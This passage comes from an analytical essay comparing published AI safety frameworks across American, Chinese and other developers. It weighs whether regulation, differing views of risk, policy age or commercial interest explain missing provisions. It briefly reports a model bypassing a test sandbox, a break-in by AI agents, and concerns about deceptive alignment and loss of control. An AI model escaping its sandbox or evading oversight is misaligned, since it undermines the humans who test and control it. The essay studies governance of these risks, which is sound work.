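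| Weight security | Describe the protection of unreleased weights | State which attackers the security should stop |
| External review | Describe any use of third parties | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions |

California's law requires companies to write their own frameworks, which is the opposite of regulatory substitution, where state rules make those frameworks unnecessary. If China had a law like this, Chinese companies would have more provisions in their own documents. Knowing that a country regulates AI is therefore not enough to predict whether its companies will publish frameworks. That depends on whether the state writes the safety requirements itself or orders companies to write them.

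The provisions can't have come from American law, because all twelve of the frameworks METR surveyed existed before SB 53 took effect. Zhang and colleagues say the companies' frameworks instead influenced legislation in California, New York and the EU.

State law may explain some of what changed in 2026. California's SB 53 requires companies to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Meta's new promise to give the relevant authorities a risk report on internal use looks very much like preparation for that requirement. Google DeepMind added its rules on internal deployment in the same month, April 2026. Both companies may have had other reasons, but these passages could reflect legal compliance rather than a special American concern for safety.

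SB 53 is less effective at keeping a provision strong. It lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic was therefore free to drop its unconditional promise to pause. A company can also comply with vague text, such as xAI's description of procedures it "may utilize".

The European rules, as written, are stricter. Under the code, a developer must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when one of its models might reach that tier. It must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five.

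These European duties depend on where a company sells its model, not on where it has its headquarters. A Chinese developer that offers a sufficiently capable model in the EU has the same obligations as OpenAI. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to sign the code and suggested that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba consider signing. One of the largest American developers therefore shared the Chinese companies' reluctance to sign.

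### A stronger baseline

Chinese rules are not necessarily weaker overall. The Future of Life Institute concluded in the same report that domestic regulation gives Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. It cited binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and voluntary standards for managing risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that democracies build a system of AI oversight first and then seek agreements with China. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objects that this treats China as the last and most difficult participant, even though China already has an extensive system of assessment, filing, technical standards and government supervision.

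She is right that the system exists, and in one important respect it goes further than California's. China requires a chatbot to be approved before its public release, which SB 53 does not. The Chinese rules also bind companies that would not adopt safety commitments voluntarily. Before 2026, American companies chose whether to write a framework, and IBM and Inflection AI did not write one.

But the baseline is strongest in areas the five provisions do not cover. Labelling synthetic videos, for example, does not prevent the theft of model weights. Incident reporting is more relevant because it could alert the authorities to an agent that had escaped control. However, it is a less clear Chinese advantage than it was in 2025, now that California and the EU have their own reporting deadlines.

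Leaving these matters to the state is also a problem because the authorities will usually learn of an emergency from the developer. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it was willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency, which is a useful statement and more than some American companies have said. But somebody at Z.ai still has to run the tests that would reveal a dangerous model, recognise a worrying result and decide that it is serious enough to report. Without a threshold for reporting, a developer that defers to the state can end up waiting for instructions from people who don't know that anything has happened.

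The problem is worst for internal deployment. A developer may use a model for months before it applies to register a public service, and until then the regulator may have no reason to know the model exists. This is partly true of American companies too, but California at least requires them to report their own view of the risk.

The Institute recommended that both DeepSeek and Alibaba publish a foundational safety framework, along with a process for assessing risks and basic evaluations of their models. It evidently did not think Chinese rules made a framework unnecessary.

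### A proposal to require frameworks in China

Zhang and colleagues, a group of six researchers including four at Chinese universities, propose closing the gap through China's existing registration system. Their call for mandatory frameworks and tests for catastrophic risk is evidence that existing state rules do not replace the missing provisions, because the researchers would have no reason to ask for these requirements if they did.

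Their plan adds a requirement to each of the two steps in the national standard. At the documentation step, a company would also have to maintain a safety framework that defines several capability thresholds above the level of its current model and the extra safeguards it would introduce at each. At the testing step, it would have to evaluate the model for catastrophic risks as well as the 31 risks already tested for. Approval to offer the model to the public would depend on both.

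Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or set the thresholds and safeguards themselves. Letting companies choose is easier to introduce, but a company could pick a threshold that its models will never reach. Having regulators set the thresholds would prevent that, but it would mean fixing numbers in a field where the tests change every few months. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that government-led rules may be rigid, while companies that govern themselves may hide problems or fail to report them.

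They argue that the approach suits Chinese policy because the country's emergency law already divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and a safety framework would supply the first two. They compare such a framework to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which help people once a fire has started. China's national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases since February 2025, so the government has already accepted that AI could cause such an emergency.

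Supporters of a legal requirement to pause cite Anthropic's retreat from its own promise to do so among their reasons, since a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. The argument is persuasive for halting conditions but less so for the details of weight security, where a regulator may know less than the company about how an attacker would get in.

Zhang and colleagues suggest Shanghai AI Laboratory's suite as an example of the plan's new tests, but some of its limits are lenient or badly specified. If the tests were mandatory, companies would have a strong incentive to exploit these flaws, so the laboratory would need to fix them first.

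The other weakness is that registration happens late. The Interim Measures apply only to public services, so a requirement attached to registration would take effect after a developer had trained the model and probably used it internally. The framework a company filed for its current model could set rules for the next one while it was still in development, and Zhang and colleagues list suspending internal access to critically dangerous models as a possible emergency response. But regulators would have to state explicitly that the requirement covers internal use.

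A separate AI law could avoid this limit. The State Council, China's cabinet, has repeatedly indicated that one is coming. In August 2026, a senior foreign ministry official said China was accelerating its research into such a law, according to The Straits Times. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a model law under which providers would assess risks before and during deployment and manage them through a "safety risk management system" set up in advance.

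Outsiders might still see little of the result, because the proposal would have a company keep its framework with its other registration records and does not clearly require it to publish them. DeepSeek could then have halting conditions and capability thresholds that a regulator had read and approved but that did not appear in a comparison of published frameworks.

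## Different views of risk, or younger policies

State rules explain part of two gaps, so most of the difference between US and non-Western frameworks must have other causes. Developers outside the West may see the risks differently and worry more about fraud and false information than about models that escape control. They may also have started later, in which case their frameworks should resemble the ones American companies wrote at the same stage. Or they may leave provisions out for commercial reasons, since pausing a model or withholding its weights costs money in any country.

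### What each explanation predicts

A developer that doubts models could escape human control has little reason to test them for deception or to stop training if it finds any, but it would still want to keep its models from helping terrorists. If different views of risk explain the gaps, the gaps should be concentrated in the provisions on misalignment and pausing. Officials and experts in the developer's country should also rank loss of control low among AI risks.

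If the gaps exist only because the policies are young, the same gaps should appear in the first US frameworks and in those of Western companies that started late. The gaps should also shrink as a company's models become more capable, because the company then has more to guard against and more practice at testing.

If commercial interest explained the differences between frameworks, a company's nationality would matter little. Companies would readily adopt provisions that take little money or effort or that protect their own property, and would avoid or weaken those that delay a release, especially when rivals are close behind.

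The omissions in G42's and Naver's frameworks don't cluster as they would if they came from different views of risk. G42 sets conditions for halting both deployment and development but doesn't name loss of control. Naver does name it, but leaves out weight security, which is more about preventing theft than controlling rogue models. Two companies are too few to settle the question, and this test doesn't work on Chinese developers with no framework, because they lack every provision.

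### What Chinese and American documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in their original languages. They coded 430 passages by the risk or form of governance each discussed, then judged whether the two countries' positions overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly.

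Overlap between Chinese and US documents on dangerous capabilities was moderate but uneven. It was fairly strong on biological, chemical and similar weapons, although Chinese documents mentioned them less often. There was some Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and evasion of human control, but these were "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S." Different views of risk would produce this pattern, and it is the best evidence for that explanation.

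Several Chinese labs raised the risk of theft of model weights in a 2021 industry report, two years before Anthropic published the first US framework, and Tencent later described measures to stop model information leaking inside a company. Lack of awareness therefore can't explain why Chinese developers have published no security tiers.

American documents treat external auditing as desirable in itself, while Chinese ones treat it as an option for companies that lack the capacity to do their own assessments. An Alibaba white paper, for example, suggests that providers use a neutral third party if they can't carry out a security evaluation themselves. By that reasoning, a large lab with good testers doesn't need outside auditors, even if it takes the risks very seriously.

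China and the United States also classify the same danger differently. The state-affiliated Chinese institute CAICT put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography, though it later renamed the category. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already do with the internet. A filter and a pass mark are the natural remedy when weapons advice is treated as forbidden content. Treating it as a capability leads to capability thresholds, security tiers and pauses, because the developer has to ask how dangerous the model has become and what extra protection it now needs.

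This difference could explain more of the missing provisions than a low ranking of loss of control could, but the focus on content isn't unique to China. METR lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code as the threats in the framework of Cohere, a Canadian company. Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds or halting conditions either.

The comparison is limited evidence about companies. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Only 22 came from companies, compared with 115 of the Chinese passages. The American companies were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the first three to adopt safety frameworks, so they were probably more worried about these risks than American industry as a whole. Siddiqui and colleagues also collected their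 documents in April 2024, before the Chinese government published its first AI Safety Governance Framework.

### Official statements on loss of control

That framework, from September 2024, already included a loss-of-control scenario. According to The Straits Times, it did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

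These statements are good evidence that Chinese officials don't dismiss the risk, but weaker evidence of how highly they rank it, because officials can say that humans should stay in control without having to act on it. Some official warnings also concern other countries' models. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. That is a reason to strengthen Chinese networks, but it wouldn't lead Alibaba to write a misalignment criterion for Qwen.

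Attitudes to pausing AI development may differ more than attitudes to losing control of AI. The Straits Times has reported that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic. A government can fear losing control of AI and still suspect that a rival is proposing a slowdown to gain an advantage.

American leaders have been dismissive too. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future. But a government's view of a risk is evidently a poor guide to whether its companies publish safety frameworks. Nine American developers have published them under a government that avoids the word "safety". China's government warns of loss of control, yet no Chinese developer has published one.

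### How the World Internet Conference ranks the risks

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains the most detailed recent Chinese ranking of AI risks. Researchers in Beijing wrote it for the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, and published it in November. The report divides the risks into five areas and considers three of them the most pressing: misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and failures in critical systems. Social effects, such as lost jobs, build up more slowly. The report calls the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks, which include loss of control, deception and self-replication, "insufficiently understood".

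The order mostly reflects how much harm has already occurred, although different views of risk would also predict this low ranking. One source for the ranking is a count of AI incidents and hazards in the media, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Such a count will always give more weight to frequent harms, such as fraud, than to a disaster that might happen once.

The paper sets priorities for action separately from its ranking of risks, according to urgency and potential consequences. For urgent dangers with consequences that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut the system down. Test results could justify postponing deployment. The paper also recommends that developers approach research that could lead to superintelligence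 cautiously until they have established adequate safety and controllability. US frameworks contain much of this, so ranking catastrophic risks last on present evidence is compatible with wanting the provisions that Chinese companies lack.

The World Internet Conference does not present these conclusions as any institution's position, and the people behind them are not a cross-section of Chinese opinion. Zeng Yi, who led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, is also one of the seven experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index. Two staff members of SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, also contributed, as did employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent. Those employees' involvement doesn't commit their companies to anything, but it makes it unlikely that the four companies are unfamiliar with the idea of a capability threshold.

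### What the first US frameworks lacked

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, included the promise to pause, which Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Other parts were unfinished. Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for its fourth safety level, and warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was less detailed. It covered two kinds of safeguard: security for the model weights and controls on deployment. If a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company could therefore meet its commitment by testing again. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* noted at the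 time that the document said little about how the tests would work.

*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique from the same period, lists the framework's seven thresholds under autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Deception was not among these areas. The following February, Google DeepMind (2025) added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

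| Provision | In the first US frameworks | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Halting conditions | In all three | Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026 |
| Weight security | In all three | Google DeepMind recommended a level for each threshold in February 2025 |
| External review | An intention to explore it | Anthropic now promises regular compliance audits |
| Misalignment | No deception threshold at Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind addressed deceptive alignment in February 2025 |
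| Internal deployment | Google DeepMind covered only security and deployment | Google DeepMind added rules in April 2026 |

A framework's newness could therefore plausibly explain weaknesses in external review, misalignment and internal deployment, since early American frameworks were weak there too. It is a poor explanation for missing halting conditions or weight security, because the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had both in 2024, according to METR. Naver's framework lacks weight security, which those companies' frameworks already included at that time.

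Naver seems to have borrowed from that generation of documents. Its evaluation schedule uses two figures, three months and a sixfold increase, that also appear in Google DeepMind's first framework, which called for tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. If Naver took its schedule from that framework and has revised little since, some of the gaps in its own framework may date from 2024.

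### Western companies that started late

METR's count of nine elements allows a rough comparison of the companies that came after the first three. The seven Western latecomers (Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI) have 6.9 elements on average, and G42 and Naver have seven. Among companies that have written a framework, latecomers in both groups therefore lack about the same number of elements. The average for G42 and Naver is fragile because it covers only two dissimilar companies, and G42 had expert help.

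The count also favours the first three frameworks, because METR drew up its original list in 2024 from what they had in common. A company that designed its framework differently would look incomplete even if its approach were sensible.

Starting late can also be an advantage. Anthropic had no model to follow in 2023, whereas a company that starts now can copy from a dozen published frameworks. Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks came after the first three and contain all nine elements. A late start might excuse a thin first framework, but it doesn't explain why Z.ai still hasn't published one more than two and a half years after promising to.

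*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of companies, documenting 30 widely used AI agents from public information as of the end of 2025. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's had a published safety framework. Two native Chinese speakers checked the findings and looked for documents available only in Mandarin, but the researchers caution that Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

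Staufer and colleagues' finding about Z.ai is consistent with the AI Safety Index, which reports that Z.ai has no framework, because they use a broader category that includes general trust policies, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Even under this definition, ten of the 30 agents had no safety framework. Lacking one is much more common among the Chinese companies, but at least six of the ten agents came from elsewhere.

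### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Its staff collect public documents and send each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts grade the companies in the areas they know best, using an absolute standard rather than comparing them with each other. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averages their grades. The Institute also gives the experts a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of voluntary disclosure.

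| Company | Country | Published framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK, US-owned | Yes | C | D |
| Meta | US | Yes | C- | F |
| xAI | US | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | China | No | D- | F |
| Alibaba | China | No | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | No | F | F |
| Mistral | France | No | F | F |

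Companies with a safety framework received higher grades in this category than companies without one, and Mistral is in the second group with the Chinese companies. But xAI, which has a framework, scored only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none. The reviewers gave those two a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, and gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing general commitments, so a D- here does not mean that a company has a weak framework.

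The American companies Meta and xAI failed on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable AI, as did Mistral and all three Chinese companies. This suggests that a distinctively Chinese view of risk is not the main cause of poor planning for loss of control. The reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk. Views of risk may well explain some gaps, but they appear to vary by company as much as by country.

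Grades based mostly on published evidence can't show how careful a company is in private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, which is a particular problem for companies that deal mainly with a regulator on safety.

### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

Chinese models are now capable enough to need a framework. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did well in US government tests of hacking, and The Straits Times reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic published its first policy almost three years earlier, when its models were far weaker. Z.ai and Moonshot still have no frameworks, which suggests that capability alone does not prompt companies to write them.

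The Index also shows no sign of the Chinese companies catching up. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Z.ai's overall grade fell from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. Among US companies, xAI's grade fell from D to F and Meta's rose from D to D+. One-step changes mean little, because the Future of Life Institute added two indicators and a reviewer for the later edition.

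Companies' practices may be changing faster than their written policies. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 suggests the company is beginning to take dangerous capabilities seriously, and a written policy could follow. Research is also advancing. In July 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of their framework, which the World Internet Conference cites.

US frameworks have both gained and lost provisions over time. Google DeepMind added rules on manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework, but Anthropic removed the unconditional commitment to pause from its own, the oldest of all.

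### The commercial explanation

METR's count partly fits what we would expect if companies followed their commercial interests. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include weight security, which also protects the most valuable property of a company that sells access to a closed model. All twelve include accountability and a process for updates, both of which can take little effort or money. Only eight have a condition for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing, which is laborious and can only produce results the company would not welcome. Deployment safeguards are harder to classify, since they cost money and all twelve frameworks have them, but customers often want them too.

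The most direct evidence comes from the American retreat on pausing. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for changing its promise to pause. One of the Index's reviewers wrote that OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. The reviewers saw the same structural weakness in "all the developers", since a company need not apply its rules strictly if its rivals don't. They point out that this encourages a race to the bottom, because each company's weakest competitor helps set its standard.

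The effect of competition is harder to observe in Chinese developers with no framework, because they have made no commitments that they could weaken. But they do have a motive to avoid such commitments. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai rely on releasing their models openly, and a rule that could keep weights private would threaten that. Having few restrictions can also attract users. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful for the work.

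Open release is compatible with halting conditions, though. Meta published model weights under a framework that could forbid a release. Z.ai's willingness to delay GLM-5.3 also counts against the idea that companies always put speed first. Commercial interest seems to better explain why companies weaken expensive promises than why some never make any.

### Where the evidence cannot separate the explanations

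DeepSeek has no framework. It may think loss of control is unlikely, may not have got round to writing a policy, may want to release models quickly, or may regard safety as the regulator's responsibility. It didn't answer the Index's survey either, so there is little evidence to favor one explanation over another.

Views of risk are hardest to distinguish from commercial interest on the question of openness. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Z.ai's researchers argued in a paper on an early model, GLM-130B, that wide access to language models protects against harm better than restriction does. Z.ai's founder made a similar case in 2026. The company may sincerely believe this, but the belief also suits a business built on open models. Anthropic's argument that a unilateral pause would not make the world safer suits its own business just as well.

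Meta's addition of loss of control to its framework also fits two explanations. The policy may have been maturing, or Meta may have been responding to legal deadlines in the US and the EU. The Future of Life Institute notes that American companies were expanding their frameworks as those deadlines approached.

A first framework from a large Chinese developer would be much more informative than another year without one. Thresholds for weapons and hacking but none for deception would support the idea that the developer sees risk differently. Thin provisions that became more detailed with each edition would suggest that they were thin because the policy was new. If the developer also began to keep its best models private, and quickly added strong security for model weights but no condition for pausing, commercial interest would be the better explanation.
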